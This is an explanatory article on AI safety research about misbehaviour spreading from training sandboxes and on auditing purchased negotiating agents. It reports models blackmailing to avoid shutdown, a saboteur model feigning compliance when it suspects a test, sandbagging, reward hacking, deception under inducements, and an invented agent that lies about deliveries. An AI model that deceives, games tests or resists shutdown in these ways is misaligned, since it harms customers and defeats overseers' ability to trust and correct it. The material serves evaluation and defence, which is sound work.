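Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Those models had imitated bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that broad misbehaviour can also emerge when a model learns reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which means it collects the reward without doing the task as intended. This is closer to sandbox training, since the model learns the bad behaviour by pursuing a score. But the training wasn't multi-agent. A program that marks code can't trust anyone or feel cheated, so fooling it may teach a model something different from fooling a partner.

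The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment are a closer comparison on that point because they trained against a simulated juror. But their habit of inventing facts may have spread only to other persuasion tasks.

### When it stays close to its training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers can predict where bad behaviour will appear before they train the model. They fine-tuned six open models (14 to 32 billion parameters) on data such as insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then gave the models 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. GPT-5.4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100.

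To measure how far a prompt was from the training data, they used the parent model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. They averaged the activations for the training prompts to get a central point c. For a test prompt with activations x, the distance is

distance = 1 − cos(x, c),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

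The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the twelve combinations, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the network layer where the relationship was strongest. For three of the four datasets, prompts that left the model more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the effect, though not for insecure code.

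The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, models trained on the code versions gave 52.5% fewer misaligned answers on average. The test questions were conversational and resembled the advice more than the code.

This suggests, but doesn't show, how a game-like sandbox might affect later behaviour. A game with two unnamed moves and a payoff table is very different from a conversation with a customer, so a bad habit learned in the game might rarely appear in the conversation. A model would carry over more of what it learned in a realistic simulated marketplace. Developers make sandboxes realistic to help good behaviour carry over, but by the same reasoning, realism would also help bad behaviour carry over. However, Li and colleagues only fine-tuned models on written examples, and they say researchers still have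 to check whether reinforcement learning follows the same pattern.

A developer with access to the parent model's weights could take the same measurement for an agent trained in a sandbox. The developer would run the parent on the sandbox logs and on a sample of the requests the agent will receive, then test the agent most heavily on the requests closest to the logs. For a negotiating agent, these would probably be haggling and complaints about price, not requests to summarise a contract.

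The study also found a difference between behaviour learned in training and behaviour that comes from a prompt. When the researchers told untrained models to act evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, though it varied widely between models. Some agents, like those in the Bidding Arena, rewrite their own instructions. An agent that has written "bluff when necessary" into its prompt might therefore bluff on any topic, however far from the original contracts, but the buyer can read that line and delete it.

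Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Adding a random token or two to the end of a question changed the average harmfulness of the answers by as much as 50 to 75 points out of 100, and distance didn't predict these changes. A harmless answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator should ask each question in many forms.

### When later training hides it

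Before releasing an agent trained in a sandbox, developers usually add some training on helpful and honest conversations, and the agent then does well on standard safety tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training can leave bad behaviour in place, triggered by cues from the data that taught it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. It gave misaligned answers when the researchers changed the setting of the same questions to the sea. A user bored on a road trip got harmless suggestions, but 8.7% of the answers to a user bored on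 a fishing trip were misaligned.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, then asked the questions with and without an instruction to put the answer into a code template. The template resembled the insecure part of the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Ordinary questions, any mix up to 90% insecure code | With the code template, 20% insecure code | With the code template, 90% insecure code |
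| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When only a tenth of the training data was good, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But cutting the insecure share of the data from 90% to 20% reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers under the template by only about a tenth. So the good data mostly taught the model when to behave well.

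The order of training didn't change the result. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, the models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Sandbox developers are most likely to train in this order. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw the same kind of dependence on context in their reward-hacking model after safety training, so it isn't confined to models that learned from written examples.

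An agent trained in a simulated marketplace might misbehave when it sees a cue from the sandbox, such as the message format or a mention of how many rounds remain. An evaluator can test for this by putting ordinary safety questions into the sandbox's format and seeing whether the answers get worse. Testing a random sample of conversations is less effective. If a cue appears in 2% of customer conversations and the agent misbehaves in 22% of those and no others, it misbehaves in 0.44% of all conversations. A test of 100 random conversations would miss the problem about 64% of the time, while a test of 100 conversations that contain the cue would find about 22 cases.

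Some developers try to stop bad behaviour from spreading with inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so it has less reason to learn that it misbehaves in general. In a sandbox, the prompt might say that bluffing is part of the game. This worked on the standard questions, but including the same line in a later prompt brought the bad behaviour back. So did harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. By analogy, a company that opens its prompt with "This is not a game, and bluffing is forbidden" could bring back the bluffing it wants to prevent.

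Dubiński and colleagues still think these measures can be worth using, because they often remove misbehaviour that appears without cues and reduce misbehaviour that appears with them. Inoculation prompting left less conditional misalignment when models trained on their own outputs. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own outputs, so agents from a sandbox may be less prone to conditional misalignment than these experiments suggest.

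Reading an agent's written reasoning may not expose a hidden habit. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitoring models' internal activations directly. That requires access to the weights, which the buyer of a hosted agent won't have.

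### Why some good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour learned in one context can also fail to carry over to another. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used conversations without tools. In fictional tests where the models could act on their own, they sometimes did harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this gap in the training was the main cause, rather than a reward for bad behaviour elsewhere.

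They then compared several ways of further training Claude Sonnet 4 to close the gap. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives its reasons | about 3% |
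| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the ethical problem and the model only talks about it. Surprisingly, these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger set of similar dilemmas did, using just 3 million tokens compared with about 85 million. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The conversations had very little effect without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act.

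Li and colleagues' results on distance might suggest that training so different from the tests would barely affect the results. Good reasons may transfer further than bad examples, or the parent model may already have had most of the values and needed only a reminder of when to apply them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Training on close copies of a test improved results on that test without reducing bad behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So if a seller has trained an agent on the buyer's acceptance test, a good score on that test is little evidence of how the agent will behave in real use.

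A simulated market that rewards honest traders shows the agent that honesty is profitable there, but gives it no reason to be honest anywhere else. This makes it more like the 10,000 examples of good conduct than the conversations with reasons. The cooperative agents that Hsing and colleagues tested in Sugarscape fit this pattern, since they learned from speeches that gave reasons for cooperating. Nobody seems to have compared a sandbox that supplies reasons with one that supplies only rewards, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

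What a model has learned can survive later reinforcement learning. In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related run, the gains from training on the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded, so a parent model trained this way might still become dishonest in a sandbox that rewards lying.

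An agent's name can affect how it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in one of the fictional tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies usually rename the agents they buy, so they should run the tests under the new name.

What a model learns from training also depends on its parent model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models trained on different specs then went through identical alignment training and ended up with different values. A sandbox that produced honest traders from one parent model might therefore not do so with another, so a seller who upgrades the parent has to repeat the measurements.

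In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging May results, which describe the methods that worked best on one family of tests. Those tests were also fiction written by researchers, so they don't show how the models treat real users. If an agent learned its honesty in a sandbox, it is safer to assume that the honesty won't carry over to a new setting unless somebody has measured it there.

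### Competition that made a model safer

Competition in training doesn't always make a model worse. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both sides of a zero-sum game about harmful requests. The attacker reworded a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender had to answer without causing harm.

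A defender could win such a game by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked suspicious and penalised the defender for refusing them. They tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On models that had already received ordinary safety training, it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, but the attacks stayed more varied when both sides kept learning.

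We can expect this for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a plain refusal always scores zero. Because the defender can always refuse, no attack can push its score below zero at an equilibrium, so every answer counts as safe. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the scoring model rated the answer as safe. An unsafe answer with a safe rating is as much of a problem here as an undetected lie was in the bidding contests.

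The important difference is that a bidder in those contests won by pleasing a client who couldn't check its claims, whereas the defender in this game won by behaving as the developers wanted, as judged by a program that read every answer. The benchmarks also test resistance to harmful requests, which is narrower than good treatment of partners. A model that resists such requests might still overcharge a trusting customer, because nothing in this game rewarded fair dealing.

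The method also trains the same weights to attack and to defend, and only the instructions determine which role the model plays during training. Given the results on conditional misalignment, a developer should check whether text that resembles the attacker's instructions changes how the finished model treats ordinary users.

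## Auditing an agent trained elsewhere before accepting it

An imported agent is one that somebody trained in their own sandbox and now offers for use elsewhere. Its buyer didn't write the survival rule, never saw the other agents and may have only a few weeks to decide. In an invented case, a wholesaler sells ovens and refrigerators to restaurants and conducts about 50,000 negotiations a year. A software company offers it an agent that learned to negotiate in a simulated market, with a test report that lists no lies in 300 conversations. (All figures about the wholesaler are made up.)

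### Ask for the record

The wholesaler first asks the seller for documents, because the later tests depend on them.

| What to ask for | What the buyer does with it |
| --- | --- |
| The exact parent model | Runs it through every test as a baseline |
| The survival rule or reward, with the payoffs | Works out which bad behaviours paid |
| The partners | Looks for kinds of customer the agent never met |
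| All the training runs, including discarded ones | Judges whether the chosen agent was typical or lucky |
| Prompts and memory files that ship with the agent | Reads them, and tests the agent with and without them |
| Any training after the sandbox | Looks for behaviour that this training may have hidden |

In this case, the market copied the most profitable traders, and its simulated customers never found out whether a delivery came on time, so a trader lost nothing by giving a false delivery date. Before running any test, the wholesaler writes down that it expects trouble with delivery dates. It also finds the line "buyers rarely check dates" in the agent's memory file.

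The seller trained ten agents and kept the best. Suppose all ten lie in 1% of conversations. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a lie, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the chosen agent is honest, and the wholesaler needs to test it on conversations the seller didn't use to choose it.

### Run the agent beside its parent

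Automated tools can produce most of these conversations. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. One language model, the auditor, generates a situation and simulates the user and the tools. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, some of them about collusion between agents. Anthropic has since released a third version and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside Anthropic would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 scenarios. These are general, so the wholesaler still has to write its own scenarios about prices and delivery.

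A Petri score depends on how many of the scenarios give a model an opportunity to misbehave, so it means little unless the parent model goes through the same scenarios with the same auditor, judge and settings. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how much the settings matter when Petri tests coding agents. They scored reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10. With one combination of auditor and target, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration. With another, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when they gave the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. The three judge models agreed only moderately. A buyer should at least insist on a small pilot, followed by settings that stay fixed for every model.

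The wholesaler tests the parent's weights and the sandbox-trained weights, each with a plain prompt and empty memory and with the seller's prompt and memory. If the parent becomes dishonest with the seller's prompt and memory, the problem is in text that the wholesaler can edit.

### Work out how many conversations are enough

An agent that lies in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of telling no lies in 300. So at the usual 95% confidence, the seller's clean record rules out only rates above about 1%. At 1%, the wholesaler's agent would still tell about 500 lies a year. In general, if an agent tells no lies in n independent conversations, its lying rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence.

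It takes more conversations to compare two agents. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each agent needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 conversations per agent.

Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent, but conversations in the same scenario share a customer, a product and a temptation, so they tend to turn out alike. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, N conversations carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

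The seller's 300 conversations come from ten scenarios with thirty runs each, none of them about delivery dates. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.3, they are worth about 31 independent conversations, and the agent could be lying in up to 9% of situations like these. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the seller has only ten observations, and the limit rises to 26%. Extra money is usually better spent on new scenarios than on repeats.

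Reading thousands of transcripts is too slow, so a judge model has to flag the lies, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of lies (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of honest conversations (its specificity). If it flags 5% of conversations, the estimated true rate is

(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 2.3%.

About three flags in five are then false alarms, and the judge would still flag 3% of conversations with an agent that never lied. These false alarms also raise the number of conversations needed to tell a 2% lying rate from a 4% one, from about 1,140 per agent to about 2,740. If people read every flagged conversation and throw out the false alarms, the number drops to about 1,270 per agent, of which they read only 60 to 80.

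Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires a human-labelled sample with many real lies in it. Overall agreement with humans isn't enough, because if 2% of conversations contain a lie, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the labels 98% of the time.

The wholesaler writes 1,300 scenarios from its own sales records and runs all four combinations on each, and people check the flags. It counts the conversations in which the agent contradicts a file it already has.

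| | Plain prompt, empty memory | Seller's prompt and memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Parent's weights** | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| **Sandbox-trained weights** | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The seller's prompt and memory add about 1.7 points on average. The sandbox-trained weights add about 0.5, which could easily be chance. The wholesaler deletes the memory file, writes its own prompt and continues with that version of the agent. The wholesaler might be tempted to end the audit here, since 2.4% is close to the parent's 2.0%.

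### Vary the temptation, the chance of detection and the customer

An average over ordinary conversations can miss behaviour that appears only when the agent has an incentive for it. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,532 tasks, each written in two versions. The neutral version contains routine instructions, and the other adds one of four inducements: a threat, a reward, a lack of checks or a conflicting goal. Everything else stays the same, including the facts. The agent can see those facts, so if it reports a successful download just after a tool call has shown that the file doesn't exist, it can't have been misinformed.

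The table gives the share of tasks in which four of the nine models deceived, first without and then with an inducement.

| Model | Reporting the results of tool use | Long tasks with updates along the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% to 36.8% | 1.5% to 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% to 54.8% | 3.1% to 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% to 36.0% | 58.3% to 83.3% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% to 27.1% | 33.1% to 94.0% |

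A buyer who tested only the neutral long tasks would have preferred Grok 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 by a wide margin, but the order reverses when the tasks include inducements. Deception was less common in coding tasks, perhaps because running the code can expose a false claim about it, while a delivery promise is harder to check on the spot.

Of the inducements tested in the tool-use tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models. When Claude Opus 5 faced four inducements instead of one, its rate of deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Apparently the combination of a threat, a bonus and no supervision makes the invitation to cheat so obvious that the model refuses. This was tested on only one model, with inducements added in one order. Some inducements also nearly order the deception, such as a department's demand that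 the agent keep a conclusion the evidence contradicts, so the rates partly measure obedience. A buyer should test the agent with temptations it will meet in the buyer's own business, such as a sales commission.

Some deception develops over many steps. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigned one agent a series of 14 linked consulting tasks under a supervising agent, which gave feedback and kept a running score of how much it trusted the worker. During the tasks, the program introduced events such as missing data or an impatient investor, at four levels of pressure. A separate auditing model then read the whole history and found 7.1% more deceptive steps than an auditor that saw only the step after each event. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite documents by their round number. The model kept citing them incorrectly, and eventually claimed to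 have "internalized" the requirement while making the same mistake again.

The models in that study are old, but its design is worth copying, including how it calculates standard errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived in 24.8% of steps, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, calculated by treating each of the 20 runs as one observation. The runs contained between 280 and 840 steps in total, so treating every step as independent would have given a standard error of only 1.5 to 2.6 points.

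The wholesaler combines the two designs. It varies whether the agent earns a commission, whether the customer gets a tracking link that would expose a false date, and whether the customer is an experienced buyer or a first-time restaurant owner. It runs 400 scenarios for each combination, and the stock file is always open in front of the agent. With a commission, the agent and its parent make false delivery promises at these rates:

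| Customer | Agent, with tracking | Agent, no tracking | Parent, with tracking | Parent, no tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced buyer | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| First-time owner | 3% | 11% | 2% | 3% |

Training in the sandbox did change the agent's weights. The earlier comparison barely showed this because only about one in twenty scenarios involved first-time owners without tracking. When the wholesaler removes the commission, the rate of lying falls from 11% to 4%, so the lying responds to incentive and detection as a strategy would.

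Exploitation and cooperation should be measured separately. To measure exploitation, the wholesaler compares the prices the agent charges different customers for the same oven. Experienced buyers pay 4% above the lowest acceptable price and first-time owners pay 11%, while the parent charges the two groups almost the same. To measure cooperation, the wholesaler sets up negotiations in which both sides would gain if the customer accepted a later delivery for a lower price. The agent finds such a deal 81% of the time and the parent 64%. A single score for "good behaviour" would have combined the agent's improvement in bargaining with its new tendency to overcharge customers who can't tell.

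### Break the shortcuts

An agent can also pass a cooperation test without cooperating. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game with two agents. Each agent chooses from several options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up its own work for that turn. The partner can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option.

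Malenfant automatically optimized the agents' prompts for the game's score. Team success for the language model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which it paid to check on its partner's behalf fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Nobody had told the agents this, but the optimized prompts contained a rule to avoid the top option and take the next one.

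The method favoured that rule because of the scoring. When agents check for each other and succeed, each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 points. When they guess correctly without checking, each also keeps the 0.35 points for its own work and avoids the 0.10 deduction, for a total of 1.00.

To expose the shortcut, Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed the hidden regularity. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. The new versions weren't harder, since the same model with its original prompt succeeded on them 89.1% and 100% of the time. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are an even better warning for buyers, because three separate runs of the method produced prompts that all scored 100% but led to different behavior. With one prompt, the model checked every time and kept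 its perfect score after the changes. With the other two, it hardly ever checked, and its scores collapsed as Muse's had.

The remedy was to train on twins, which are situations with identical visible text but different hidden facts. No fixed rule can get all the twins right, so the agent has to check the hidden facts. When Muse was trained on twins and given credit only for checks that improved the result, it checked every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

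Twins are just as useful in an audit. The wholesaler writes 200 pairs of conversations that differ only in the stock file, which the agent must now open itself. In one twin the oven is in the warehouse, and in the other it is three weeks away. The agent opens the file in 30% of conversations and gets both twins right in 31% of pairs. The parent opens it in 92% of conversations and gets both right in 90% of pairs. The agent does worse because expensive items were always in stock in the simulated market, as the seller's logs show. This fault is separate from the lying, because an agent that hasn't checked the file doesn't know that its promise is false. It is also easier to fix, since ordinary software can put the stock figures into every conversation.

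An auditor can also use Malenfant's game to distinguish strategic helpfulness from a more settled kind. In a version with scripted partners, checking is worth 1 point to the team, of which the agent receives a share α. The agent loses 0.35 points of its own work plus a fee k, so it gains from checking only if α > 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked just below that threshold and always checked just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions in which it lost by doing so, although it understood the payoffs. That looks like a disposition to help, but in the full game, where agents had to manage the whole exchange themselves, Fable 5 checked only 26.7% of the time, and never at the highest fee. Results from one version of a game are therefore not enough to judge an agent's character.

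### Train a partner against the agent

The tests so far cover only situations that somebody thought of. An opponent that learns can find others, as the small model did when it discovered that GPT-OSS-120B would accept false rules as true. The buyer freezes the agent and trains another model to negotiate with it, rewarding that model for a particular result. The buyer then repeats the training against the parent model for comparison, because almost any model will give in to an opponent that has had enough practice.

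The buyer should reward a simulated customer for causing the failure that the buyer worries about. The wholesaler trains two such customers. The first earns points for getting a low price, to test whether the agent would give away the firm's money. It learns to invent offers from competitors, and gets below the price floor in 12% of conversations with the agent and 13% with the parent. The second earns points whenever the agent promises a date that the stock file rules out. It learns to write like a nervous beginner whose restaurant opens tomorrow, and the agent then makes a false promise in 35% of conversations, compared with 8% for the parent.

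The 35% doesn't predict how often real customers will hear a false promise, because few of them will use exactly those words. It does show that ordinary, polite messages can bring out the behaviour, which is much more worrying than a failure that needs a string of nonsense characters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), an earlier method of this kind, which searches for prompts that trigger rare failures, needs a lot of computing power. If the agent runs on the seller's servers, the buyer also needs the contract to permit the search, since many sellers' terms forbid automated attacks.

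### Check whether it recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. In the audit, a simulated employee ordered the model to release another model without authorisation. It refused, but in its reasoning it had considered whether this was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have scored it as good behaviour.

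More realistic tests make agents less likely to say they are being tested. For Petri's second version, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages from the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of such statements by a median of 47.3%, a figure that doesn't count suspicions the models left unstated. But when the opportunity to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material, some models missed it, so an auditor has to check that the agent noticed the opportunity before crediting it with resisting.

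Another way to measure a test's realism is to show a model a test transcript beside a real one and have it pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the test half the time. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that the model picked Petri's tests for reward hacking only 4.6% of the time. When the tests used real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases, that rose to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about those models, but the tests were still easy to spot.

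A company with its own records can do better than an outside auditor. The wholesaler takes 500 past negotiations, cuts each one just after the customer asks about delivery, and has the agent write the next message, which nobody sends. The customers' words, the prompt and the tools are all real. The agent makes false promises in 3.2% of these replays and in 2.4% of the 1,300 simulated scenarios, a difference that could be due to chance. A large gap would have meant that the simulated tests were no guide to real use. The small gap is weaker evidence that they are a guide, because a replay covers a single message and the agent can't see what its answer leads to.

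### Look inside where the weights are available

If the seller hands over the weights of both agent and parent, the buyer can examine what training changed. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one such method, logit diff amplification. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines how likely that token is. The method exaggerates the difference that training made:

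amplified score = agent's score + a × (agent's score − parent's score)

Suppose the odds of producing a word that starts a false promise are 1 in 10,000 for the agent and 1 in 100,000 for the parent. Training has multiplied the odds by ten, and with a = 2 the method multiplies them by ten twice more, to about 1 in 100. At that rate, an auditor could find a false promise in an afternoon. If a is too high, the text stops making sense. The result also shows only what the agent might do, so the buyer still has to measure how often the unaltered agent does it.

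The fine-tuning study mentioned above suggests learning speed as another signal. An auditor briefly trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only a limited part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than one that doesn't. The test depends critically on how many weights are adjusted, and the auditor must already suspect a specific behaviour.

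A simpler test that raw access to a model allows is to have it write the other side of the conversation. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. When they made it generate users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed its hidden behavior. An agent from a simulated market might similarly write like the traders it trained with. When the wholesaler tries this, many of the invented customers mention how many rounds are left. It reruns some of its tests with that phrase added, in case the phrase triggers habits from the simulation, and finds no change.

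Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations do not reliably help auditors. *AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. An automated investigator examined them with different tools. The activation-based tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the hardest, partly because they produced false leads. The best tools generated large numbers of varied prompts and did not need access to the activations.

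### How often audits find what somebody hid

Blind audits give a rough idea of how far to trust the procedure. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is, or whether it is there, try to find it. In the first well-known blind audit, by Marks and colleagues (2025), human teams looked for a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in the reward. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set a harder problem at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of their models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, while others had harmless oddities meant to mislead the auditors.

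| Audit | Hidden behaviour | Who looked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and colleagues | Exploiting the reward | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly; 2 of 5 once the team could train the models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | One person with an automated auditor | All 5 models classified correctly |
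| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | The automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 different behaviours | An automated investigator | 35.5% of attempts by chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

The results differ in large part because some models were harder to catch than others. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained their saboteurs to hide, and the human auditor needed less than two hours. In the underperformance exercise, coin tosses would have classified two or three models correctly on average. The auditors flagged all three harmless models at first, so false accusations were as much of a problem as missed detections. The automated investigator's results benefited from ten guesses per attempt, but it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer new.

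The automated auditor failed on the two subtler saboteurs even though it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and the sabotage didn't show up in the averages or the final summary. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 instead of 3, the average rises by less than 0.06. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and a buyer should do the same before looking at any average.

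Against a baseline of the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would the two harmless models, because extra training had made them more erratic too. An agent from a sandbox will probably differ from its parent in many harmless ways, so a difference is a reason to read its transcripts but not enough on its own to reject it.

It is unclear whether a disposition that developed in a sandbox would be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues think that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that because their own models were trained directly to deceive evaluators, they may be harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident.

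### Decide

The buyer should set its limits before it sees the results, then check the upper end of each estimate against those limits. Eight false promises in 400 conversations is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 3.6%.

| Decision | When it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | The upper estimates stay within the limits for every kind of customer, the agent does no worse than its parent, and it passes the twins |
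| Restrict | It fails only under conditions that the buyer can reliably keep it away from |
| Retrain | The failure has a known cause in the training, and the seller will change it and submit the new agent to a fresh audit |
| Refuse | It fails in the buyer's ordinary business, it behaves worse when it seems not to suspect a test, or the seller withholds the record |

The wholesaler, which had set a limit of 4% for false promises, chooses to restrict the agent's use. The agent may negotiate only with experienced buyers and without the seller's memory file, and software supplies the stock figures and checks every date before a message goes out. First-time owners get a human salesperson. The wholesaler also asks the seller to retrain the agent in a market where customers notice late deliveries and some of them are beginners. It keeps its test scenarios private so the seller can't train on them,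 and it will still write new ones for the retrained agent.

This restriction works only if the wholesaler can tell who is experienced. A beginner who buys through a company account, or who writes confidently, could still end up with the agent. The date check also doesn't cover claims that can't be verified from a file, such as how reliable an oven is.

An audit of this kind cannot settle every question. An audit of 3,000 conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 negotiations, though the wholesaler could expect about five of them a year. An agent that reliably recognised tests and did not reveal that it had done so could pass every stage that depends on behaviour, and the tools for inspecting its internal workings are not yet good enough to rule that out. A buyer also cannot test the agent in advance against customers who have spent six months learning its habits,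 or against the agents that some of those customers will soon send to negotiate for them.

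## Releasing the agent in stages and checking for later change

The wholesaler's audit covers one version of the agent, with no memory file, dealing with that month's customers. A passed audit doesn't stay valid indefinitely, because all of this can change after release. The agent may keep learning, the seller may replace its underlying model, and customers or competitors may start using their own agents.

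### When the agent keeps learning

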